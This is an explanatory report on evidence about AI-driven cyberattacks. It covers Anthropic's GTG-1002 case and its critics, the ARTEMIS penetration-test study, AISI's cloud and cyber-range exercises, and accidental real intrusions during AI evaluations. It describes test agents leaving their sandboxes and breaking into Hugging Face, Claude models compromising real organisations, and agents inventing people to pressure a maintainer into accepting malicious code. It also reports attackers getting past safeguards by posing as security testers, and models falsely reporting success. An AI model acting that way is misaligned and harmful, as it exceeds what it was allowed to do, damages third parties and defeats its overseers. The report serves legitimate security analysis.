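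Critics were also unimpressed by the attack. Beaumont said the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing defences could detect them. Ars Technica pointed to the small number of successes and asked whether the group might have done better with more human involvement. It also reported that many researchers compared AI with hacking toolkits such as Metasploit, which have been useful for decades without making attackers much more capable. Daniel Card, another security researcher, complained that most organisations still fail at basics such as decent passwords and patching, so attackers can ruin them with simple scripts.

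Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Everyone else, he said, had to put up with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". A study from earlier in 2025 gave his doubts some support. As The Record noted, Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found that virtually none of the popular models could autonomously attack a network of several machines.

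Critics suspected that the report was advertising. A report that Claude can do the work of ten hackers is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also makes the product look powerful. Card called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Meta released open models, so it had an interest too. Graham used the case to argue for strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China, so Anthropic had policy reasons as well as commercial ones to publicise it.

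The Stack also recalled that Anthropic had exaggerated before. In 2024 its chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, wrote that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan showed that the model had apparently invented both the bug in Clinton's example and the patch for it. Clinton replied that the post was for a broad, non-expert audience.

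Anthropic had to correct the report on GTG-1002 as well. It originally wrote in the website summary that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second", and the next day changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original figure was at least hundreds of times too high. At three requests a second, 5,000 requests would take nearly half an hour. Anthropic had cited the campaign's speed as part of its evidence for the AI's autonomy.

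### The replies

Klein answered the main complaint by saying that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. Graham later confirmed that the recipients included competing AI companies. This shows that the indicators existed, but it doesn't help anyone outside those agreements check the story.

If the tools were off-the-shelf and existing products could detect them, as Beaumont said, most of the missing fingerprints would have been of little use to defenders. Addresses from the group's private network might have helped more. The stronger objection to the secrecy is that it prevented verification, and Klein's reply doesn't address that.

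Anthropic could read the instructions that the operators gave Claude and the commands that Claude wrote in response, and could link accounts that were attacking different organisations. An organisation under attack sees scans, logins and database queries, but usually can't tell whether a person, a script or a language model is behind them. It also can't see that the same operators are working on many other targets. Anthropic's records are better evidence than a victim's logs of what the AI did, but worse evidence of what the attack achieved.

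Even at the corrected speed, the requests came several times a second, faster than anyone can type, so something automated was sending them. But a script could send small, fixed tasks to a model just as quickly, so Anthropic overstates the case when it writes that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". The content of the sessions, such as Claude choosing what to try next after seeing the result of a scan, is much better evidence of autonomy, but Anthropic described it only in general terms.

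The best answer to the complaint about familiar tools is that attackers are limited by labour as well as technique. If Claude works for four hours for every ten minutes of review, one operator could in principle keep about 25 such jobs going at once. If Claude works for only one hour for every ten minutes, it is about seven. These figures ignore the time spent untangling false reports, but even the lower one would be a big change for a team that used to need a skilled person at the keyboard throughout. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It argued that technical skill no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that orchestration, the organising of AI agents and tools into a working attack, now did. (The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught, and the most skilled may be better at avoiding that.)

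Scale also makes the low success rate less reassuring. Four break-ins from 30 attempts would be a poor result if each attempt took a team several weeks, but not if it took one operator about an hour. The group picked its targets, some of them large and presumably well defended, whereas the criminal in the GTG-2002 case took whatever the scans turned up and affected at least 17 organisations with less automation. Anthropic also began banning accounts within weeks of the first confirmed attack, so it may have interrupted some of the 26 or so attempts that failed. Ars Technica reasonably asked whether people would have done better, but nobody has published a success rate for similar groups working without AI.

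The group's methods partly answer Tentler's objection. Claude made things up for these attackers too, but they worked around this with a purpose-built framework and human checks between stages. Later tests fit this account, since none of the seven models in AISI's first comparison completed The Last Ones. It would have been surprising if Claude had got through a large company's network unsupervised in September 2025, but much less surprising with someone checking its work and sending it back when it went wrong.

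Several experts took the report seriously without accepting everything in it. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Michael Coates, a former head of security at Mozilla, told Congress that the methods may not have been new but that using AI to coordinate a whole attack was a critical development. Saade agreed that AI gave attackers speed and scale, but wondered whether that was enough for them to choose it over other kinds of automation.

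Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, went further in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, treating the campaign as a largely autonomous attack that current defences weren't built for. These endorsements offer informed opinions about what Anthropic's account would mean if it is accurate, but no independent evidence that it is. Lee and Coates both placed the targets in the United States, but Anthropic had described a global list that included foreign governments.

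The same caution applies to MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers' methods. The entry lists the campaign's techniques one by one, providing some of the detail djnn wanted, but nearly all of it cites a single source and closely follows Anthropic's report. It describes the group as "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's description.

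Anthropic seems to have acted on the criticism. Its next threat report, in September 2026, included indicators of compromise, and security experts largely praised it, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). The indicators make the company's newer cases easier to check, but not the two from 2025.

### What survives without the percentage

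By mid-2025, people were using a commercial AI model to do hands-on work inside real organisations' networks. That conclusion doesn't depend on the 80–90% figure or the attribution to China. The work included finding weaknesses, collecting passwords, searching databases and, in at least one case, writing and using an exploit. Attackers got past the model's safeguards for a time by claiming to be doing security testing. In the more automated campaign, people still chose the targets, approved the important steps and had to check the results.

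This minimum depends on Anthropic's honesty, but there are good reasons not to suspect that it made the story up. Graham described GTG-1002 under oath. Anthropic also says that it notified affected organisations and the authorities and gave indicators to rival companies, so many people could have contradicted a false account. Exaggeration is a more realistic worry, and it would mostly affect claims that outsiders can't check.

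Those include how many organisations the attackers broke into, what they took, whether GTG-2002's victims paid, and who was behind GTG-1002. Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate Claude's share of the work or find out how often it falsely reported success. Anthropic could settle both questions without naming a victim by publishing an anonymised log for each target that shows when a person stepped in, which successes Claude reported, and whether they were real.

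## Have AI agents broken into real organisations with little human steering?

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Within weeks, Anthropic and AISI found accidents in their own tests. These cases are the most direct evidence so far on whether hacking skills shown in tests transfer to real attacks, because the targets were real and no person was steering the attack. Researchers had also let agents attack live systems with the owners' permission, and those tests are better for comparing AI with people.

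### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes one on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them for at least ten hours' work. They gave several AI agents the same target and the same kind of computer to work from.

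The main agent was ARTEMIS, a scaffold that Lin and colleagues built. A supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module checks each finding before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. They scored each flaw for technical difficulty and severity.

The best version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, behind a person with 111.4. Third place had 90, and a critical flaw earned 8 points for severity alone, so one more such discovery could have changed the order. Lin and colleagues designed both the agent and the scoring rule, but a different rule would probably not have changed ARTEMIS's rank much. It would have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid flaws.

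ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws. The ten human testers found 49 between them, not counting duplicates, but individually they found between 3 and 13, or about seven on average. The combined total is more useful for judging the network than for comparing ARTEMIS with a single tester. Most flaws were found by only one or two testers, so even the best testers missed the majority of them.

The two versions' costs are also easy to confuse. The version that came second used models from several companies and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18 an hour in their abstract is for a version that ran only on GPT-5 and came seventh. Over ten hours, the more expensive version works out at about $66 per valid flaw and the cheaper one at about $30. An average tester at $60 an hour would cost about $87.

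Those sums leave out the work of checking wrong reports, and ARTEMIS produced these much more often than the people did. Two of the 11 reports from the better version were wrong, as were five of the 11 from the cheaper one, compared with two of the 71 from the ten people. In one wrong report, ARTEMIS said it had logged in with a default password when the site had only sent it back to the login page.

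ARTEMIS worked through text commands and had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. It did break into an old server that the people had given up on because their browsers would not load the page.

Lin and colleagues then picked four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed and gave it hints of varying strength. It found each one at least once. They concluded that it mainly struggled to recognise where a flaw might be, and could usually exploit one once it knew where to look. A person steering such an agent could supply some of that judgement, so its score alone probably understates what the two could do together.

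CTF scores would have been poor predictors of the agents' ranks on the live network. The table shows each agent's rank among the 15 entrants that found anything. CyAgent is the scaffold from Cybench, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Agent and model | Cybench score | Valid flaws on the live network | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | – | 9 | 95.2 | 2nd |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 6 | 53.2 | 7th |
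| Codex, GPT-5 | – | 4 | 38.6 | 11th |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 4 | 23.6 | 14th |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 4 | 19.4 | 15th |

When both ran on GPT-5, ARTEMIS beat CyAgent by less than three percentage points on Cybench, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as many points. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept going for the whole period. This fits the results from cyber ranges, where keeping a long attack organised seemed to be partly a separate skill. Claude Sonnet 4 also did slightly better than GPT-5 on the network despite scoring 11 points lower on Cybench, but the researchers ran each setup only once on the network, so this small difference could easily be luck.

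The study did not test whether an agent could avoid being caught. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The agents had to report flaws, and had no reason to steal anything or stay hidden. The best human testers tended to use one flaw to get further into the network, as a real intruder would need to do, while ARTEMIS usually reported a flaw and moved on.

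### AISI attacks its own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the institute's research platform. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real users or data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, so they didn't have to break in first, and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.

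One model found a way to reach other users' work by combining five steps, using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is good evidence that models can chain steps together on a system that professionals built for their own use, as well as on artificial test ranges. AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens for the whole exercise.

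The number of false alarms depended on the method. Models that only read the source code produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit, and some were compromises that AISI had made deliberately. This method was the easiest to start, but it required the most human work because senior engineers had to sort through the reports. Agents that could test their ideas on the running system gave more conclusive results, much as Claude had done with Firefox.

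The basic alerting product missed everything, but a more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to take over credentials and some unexpected network traffic. AISI doesn't say whether staff would have reacted quickly enough to stop a real attack.

### Four and a half days in July

While OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires models to write working exploits, some of the agents left the test environment and reached the internet. They apparently worked out that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and they broke into its systems to get them. AISI had counted the same kind of shortcut in its CTFs, but this one involved another company's computers.

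Hugging Face, the victim, published its account first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose model was responsible, and described the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The attackers were inside the company for roughly two and a half days of that period, according to Hugging Face, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

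The agents collected credentials, moved through several groups of Hugging Face's internal machines and read some internal datasets. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to be connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. They also read some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets or its published software.

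Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself by correlating several signals, using software in which a language model sorts through security alerts. Much of the activity took place over a weekend. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response to this intrusion was slower.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. OpenAI had reduced its own models' refusals for the test, so for a time the attacking agents worked under fewer restrictions than the defenders' tools.

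OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, which Hugging Face had already revoked.

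This is much stronger evidence than Anthropic could offer for GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, when outsiders had to rely on the AI company alone. Here the victim, Hugging Face, reconstructed the attack from logs and described it as autonomous before it had any relationship with OpenAI over the incident that it might want to protect. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also studied what the agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review is weaker evidence about anything before or after.

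People steered very little of the attack on Hugging Face. They told the models to solve hacking problems by advanced means, but the agents picked the target and decided how to attack it. The operators of GTG-1002 had kept much closer control.

The attacker was a large group of AI agents, so calling it "an AI agent" is misleading. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside review, writes that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 17,600 recovered actions come to an average of only about 25 for each of the 700. Some agents may have done most of the work while others contributed almost nothing, but an attacker copying the operation might need to pay for a very large team. We therefore can't estimate the cost of this intrusion from the price of a single run on a cyber range.

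### Looking for other accidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three real organisations across six of them. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environments.

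These break-ins needed far less skill than the one at Hugging Face. Claude exploited weak passwords and services that required no password. In the most serious case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one.

Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site, apparently believing that the site was part of the simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the software in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

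The models behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but dismissed it. The unreleased model, which was the newest, stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

The figure of six runs out of 141,006 doesn't measure how often AI agents succeed at breaking into real organisations, because Anthropic hadn't asked any of them to attack one and most runs presumably never encountered one. It is more worrying that the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, three months before Anthropic went looking.

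The agents were less successful in AISI's accident at the end of July. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. It was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs in total. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21% of Mythos 5's runs (9 of 43) included such an action, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's (1 of 35) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The actions weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and notes that later agents found and used, so the 21% is an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

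In the worst attempt, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that several cases had come close to causing it and that alert people had prevented it. After about three days of unauthorised activity, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the test system and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

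The agents' mistaken beliefs may explain part of this. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the task without going outside the permitted limits. But agents also went outside them in runs where they had what they needed, so fixing the instructions would not have been enough to prevent this.

In September the Australian government revealed another case, from June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a site belonging to the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

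Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three government systems besides the portal may have been compromised, and that Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive about how late the company disclosed the breach. OpenAI may not have caused the whole delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra. The case adds a government body to the victims, but it is weaker evidence of skill than the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents had to get through many internal systems.

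### Attackers who meant to do it

Warnings from CISA and the NCSC, and Anthropic's September threat report, show that criminals and spies also used AI agents in 2026. These sources are less informative about how much the agents did on their own.

One of the larger cases involved the Mexican government. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, a wiki entry, summarises findings that the security firm Gambit Security published in February 2026 after recovering some of the attacker's materials. A single operator used two AI platforms against nine government targets over about seven weeks. The entry's claim that this would previously have taken a team is plausible, but like Anthropic's claim that Claude did the work of ten people, it is an estimate of how much AI helped, made without a comparison to work done without AI. A person seems to have run the campaign throughout.

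The security company Sysdig reported a smaller case, in which an AI agent helped an intruder get from an exposed machine to the victim's cloud credentials and then further into the victim's systems. Rogue AI Agent Tracker's *Week ending June 5* (2026) counts it as a clear example of an agent carrying out several stages of a real attack, but not of an agent acting independently. An AI model writes that blog automatically, so it is useful mainly as a pointer to Sysdig's report.

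The least supervised intrusions in 2026 were accidents in tests, while people usually directed the documented crimes. This is likely partly because the AI companies were running their strongest models with reduced safeguards, while criminals often use weaker models. Criminals may also want to stay in control, because an agent that picks its own victims could attack one they would rather leave alone, or attract enough attention to get them caught.

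Investigators also know more about the accidents than about the criminal attacks, because OpenAI and Anthropic could read what their own agents had done and establish that nobody had stepped in. Investigators can rarely tell that from a victim's logs, so some criminal attacks may already be as autonomous as the one on Hugging Face without anybody being able to prove it.

### From one intrusion to the next

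The agents at Hugging Face had operational capability in the full sense. They attacked a real company with working defences and seem to have reached the data they were looking for before the company shut them out. This case is evidence against the claim that success in exercises never carries over to real organisations.

It also suggests that a model's failure on a test can be falsely reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, didn't complete AISI's Zero Energy range in any run. The unreleased model may have done the hardest parts of the Hugging Face break-in, and hundreds of agents working together had advantages that a single run on the range lacks. Still, a policymaker who saw only the Zero Energy result might have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol posed little threat to a reasonably secure company.

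It is much less clear how often such an attack would succeed elsewhere. The agents got into Hugging Face through its processing of datasets that strangers upload, which the company describes as the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". A bank or a law firm doesn't normally run material from the public in this way, though it will have other weaknesses. The known accidents also tend to be ones in which an agent had some success. To estimate a success rate, researchers would also need to count the organisations that agents tried and failed to enter.

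Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models, which were missing in its three incidents, would have blocked what Claude did. If that is right, an ordinary customer could not simply have repeated the incidents. But the GTG-1002 operators got past Claude's safeguards for a time, and open models need not have any. Safeguards therefore limit who can do this now, but they will limit it less as open models improve.

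Detection would stop only some kinds of attack. Hugging Face noticed the intruders and removed them, while the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so good monitoring evidently helps. But two and a half days inside a company can be long enough to copy the data an intruder is after. Damaging machinery would probably take longer, and none of the accidental intrusions is known to have affected a physical system.

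## What do the results say about power, water and other critical infrastructure?

AI systems have completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and in January 2026 an intruder used AI to look for a way into a real water utility's controls. Other attackers disrupted US water systems that summer, but it is unclear whether AI helped them. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that AI caused a power cut or stopped a water supply.

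### From the office network to the pumps

An attacker who controls a utility's office network may still be unable to reach its pumps, because a well-designed utility keeps its operational technology (OT) on a separate network. The equipment is also unfamiliar to most hackers. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) attributes the difficulty of attacking industrial systems to their distinct structures, proprietary communication protocols and mix of IT and OT. Much of the equipment is old, and two plants that do the same job may use different makes.

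An attacker who reaches the controls must also know how to cause damage with them. For example, the attacker has to know which valve to open, and may also need to know the normal pressure and how long the staff have to react. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this knowledge as the main barrier to serious damage.

Some protections don't depend on computers. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the software is doing. Trend Micro, a security company, points out that real plants include mechanical processes that no controller runs and steps that depend on people. Staff can also run many plants by hand, as some US water utilities did during the attacks of summer 2026.

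All of these barriers have gaps. Separating networks, for example, doesn't protect a controller that can be reached directly from the internet. According to Help Net Security, a group that US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran has been attacking such controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. The group needed neither an exploit nor access to the office network.

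Safety functions can also fail if they run on the controller that the attacker has reached. The security firm IOActive (2026), summarising an official update from July, reports that attackers changed a controller's program at one US victim so that its safety shutdown and alarms no longer worked. US agencies quoted by SecurityWeek warned that even when physical safety systems prevent a catastrophe, attackers may still cause smaller effects, which may be all they want.

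Industrial systems are also more fragile than office networks. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt them, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. An AI agent that tries a hundred things on an office network mainly risks setting off an alarm, but on an industrial network it could accidentally stop the process the network controls.

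### When losing the office is enough

An attacker can disrupt critical infrastructure without reaching its controls or knowing how it works. In May 2021, ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and didn't restart it for about five days. Petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel.

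Such a stoppage can cause large economic damage. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production after a cyberattack in 2025 and reported about £196 million in direct costs (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The NCSC thought the attack had contributed to the UK's weak growth that quarter.

Services vary greatly in how much they depend on their office systems. A water company can usually keep pumping without its billing system, but a hospital without patient records, or a bank without its databases, has lost much of what it needs to operate. The distinction between IT and OT therefore gives hospitals and banks little protection. Some systems also fall between IT and OT. SANS, the training institute, warns that defenders have concentrated on controllers and overlooked the systems that operators use to see and manage a process. If these operator systems fail, the plant has an operational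 problem wherever the malicious software is.

The results on office networks therefore matter for infrastructure, even though AISI's Zero Energy range had no pumps. A model that can take over a company's network could help a ransomware gang carry out an attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline.

### Cooling Tower

The most direct public test of AI attacks on industrial control systems is AISI's Cooling Tower, a cyber range with a seven-step attack. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the most recent models (up to February 2026) completed only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and the best run completed three. Even so, they were the first models to complete any steps reliably.

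In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range. AISI cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the IT sections. The result therefore doesn't show whether it could have handled the rest of the range.

In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. A complete run requires getting through both the range's IT sections and its industrial steps, so these three runs are better evidence about OT than anything in the April result. In its announcements, AISI didn't specify how many of the seven steps are IT and how many are industrial, or where the other seven runs failed. Much of the improvement may have come from getting better at the ordinary IT work that had stopped the earlier version.

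Cooling Tower seems to have been hard for its length. The same version of the model completed the 32-step corporate range, The Last Ones, twice as often. If the steps within each range were equally difficult, the model's success rate per step would be 0.3^(1/7), or about 84%, on Cooling Tower, compared with about 98.4% on The Last Ones. Each step of Cooling Tower would then be about ten times as likely to end a run. But AISI may have divided the shorter attack into bigger steps, so this doesn't prove that industrial steps are ten times harder.

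The completed runs also required less than an attack on a working plant would. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower had no defenders, so no operator could notice a problem, disconnect the controllers and take over by hand. But the result is from May, and newer models have since broken into a much better protected office network, so the IT sections that stopped Mythos Preview in April would probably not stop them.

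### A plan for an attack

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a much larger study. According to Sabin, it ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan for attacking an industrial system. The models received information about a potential target and had to work out the steps that would achieve a given objective. The results varied enormously:

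| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The best three | About 90% |
| Strongest non-US open model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the 2,520 attempts evenly, each model made about 250, and the margin of error on a 90% score would be about four percentage points. Luck can't explain the gap between the best models and the others. It is less clear why three frontier models did worse than an open one. Some may have refused to plan attacks, so their scores may reflect their safeguards as well as their skill, but Sabin doesn't report how Frenos counted refusals. Frenos also didn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't compare its results with other tests of the same models.

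The 90% is a success rate for plans that nobody had to carry out. A plan that is correct given the information supplied can still fail at a real plant if that information is out of date, a connection the plan relies on doesn't exist, or staff notice the attack halfway through. The score therefore doesn't directly measure how often an attack would succeed, though planning is still a useful skill for an attacker, particularly one who has never worked with industrial equipment.

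Sabin's article describes the models as "blueprinting" attacks, which is fair. But its headline says that AI is getting better at "hacking power, water systems", and someone who read only that would reasonably think that models had broken into some, at least in a simulation. Showing that AI is "getting better" would also require results from at least two dates, and the article's figures compare ten models with one another but include no earlier round of the same test.

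Frenos sells a platform for simulated penetration tests of industrial systems (CIO Influence, *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*), so alarming results are good for its business. The figures could still be too low. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said the researchers used a relatively simple scaffold and that a more capable one might have helped the models.

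### Industrial competitions and testbeds

AI agents have done well in capture-the-flag contests with industrial themes. Dragos, an industrial security company, ran one in 2025 with 34 challenges, which included analysing industrial network traffic and the software inside controllers. Alias Robotics' *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's own AI agent solved 32 of them and came sixth. The agent briefly led the contest and reached 10,000 points in 5.4 hours, scoring points 37% faster than the top five human teams did on average.

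The agent then slowed to about a quarter of its earlier rate, scoring its other 8,900 points over the next 18.6 hours. Some slowdown is expected, since the easy challenges go first. Alias Robotics paused the agent after 24 hours, so its final rank may understate what it could have done. The company sells the agent and is the only source for these details. It describes the run both as "fully automated" and as having minimal human intervention.

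The contest is decent evidence that proprietary industrial protocols, one of the obstacles Cary and Cebul listed, no longer stop AI. However, a solver can capture a flag without knowing how the same actions would affect a real water supply.

The US Department of Energy has built a testbed, Stormbreaker, that could give more informative results. CESER (2026), the department's cybersecurity and emergency response office, announced it in July with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Stormbreaker tests AI systems in simulated power systems and other operational technology (OT) environments. Users can change one part of the setup at a time, such as the instructions, tools or target, and measure how much difference each change makes. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

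Both methods would help with the problems in the tests described above. Running the same model with and without a tool would show how much of a result comes from the tool. Making the target harder in stages would show what stopped the model, which a total of three runs out of ten doesn't show. CESER's announcement contains no model results. It presents the testbed as a way for utilities to learn both how attackers might use AI and how well it can help with defence.

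### The water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented use of AI in an attempt to reach a real utility's controls was in January 2026, against the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack was part of the wider campaign against Mexican government bodies that Gambit Security uncovered. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the materials Gambit recovered from the attacker contained substantial evidence that Claude and OpenAI's GPT models had carried out core parts of the intrusion. Such materials are much better evidence of AI use than a guess based on the style of malicious code.

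According to SecurityWeek, Claude did most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion and writing tools. It examined a login page for a system connected with the industrial side, selected password guessing as the best way in, and looked up the manufacturer's documentation to prepare its guesses. Two rounds of automated guessing failed. The attacker then moved on to stealing data elsewhere, and SecurityWeek reports that Dragos found no evidence of access to any control systems.

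In *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos has since advertised its report as describing the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment". This is defensible if an attempt counts as an attack, but Dragos doesn't mention there that the attempt failed. It also says that the AI "autonomously" identified and targeted the industrial systems. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, written for the water industry, concludes from the same case that AI-enabled attacks are "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated". Both could be right if Claude picked out the industrial login page by itself during a campaign that a person was directing.

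WaterISAC was more concerned about the attacker's lack of experience. The attacker had shown no OT expertise, yet found a possible route to the controls and began pursuing it within hours of getting into the office network. A novice without AI might not have recognised what the login page was for.

The failure is only mildly reassuring. The attacker apparently didn't get past that login page because the password wasn't on Claude's list. Many industrial devices still have their default passwords, and the same attempt might have worked on one of them. But even after logging in, the attacker would have had to work out how to affect the water supply.

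### The attacks of summer 2026

A few months later, attackers disrupted real water systems. CISA counted more than 100 US water systems targeted in July 2026 alone, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Some utilities had to operate by hand or issue boil-water notices. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, reported in August that the attackers had affected water pressure in some towns, though the disruption seemed limited overall. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, described the suspects as groups linked to Iran, but the attribution was still unsettled.

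In the same weeks, five US agencies, including the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI, issued the official warning about AI-generated attack scripts. Their joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), concerned industrial controllers made by Siemens. It doesn't make clear whether the attackers had gone beyond reconnaissance and developing their tools. It lists changing data on controllers among their current activities, but elsewhere says they were preparing to make such changes.

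The advisory doesn't identify the attackers or say that the scripts caused any of the disruption in July, so it doesn't establish that AI caused the boil-water notices. Readers could draw that conclusion from the headline of Sabin's August article. The article does make a link plausible, because it says the scripts target a kind of device that played a key role in the water attacks. But the attacks on exposed controllers that Help Net Security describes needed no exploit, so attackers could have affected the water pressure without AI.

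The advisory also says that AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. This is a claim about uplift, but the agencies give no measurement or comparison to support it. They also don't explain how they knew AI had written the scripts, although they may have good intelligence they can't publish. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* added in its headline that the attacks were at an "unprecedented scale", but the advisory doesn't give the number of victims or compare the scale with that of earlier attacks.

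Two attacks on power systems took place in the same period. The Telegraph reported in August that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the wider supply. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American cases. He said the type of plant and the devices the hackers had reached were still unknown.

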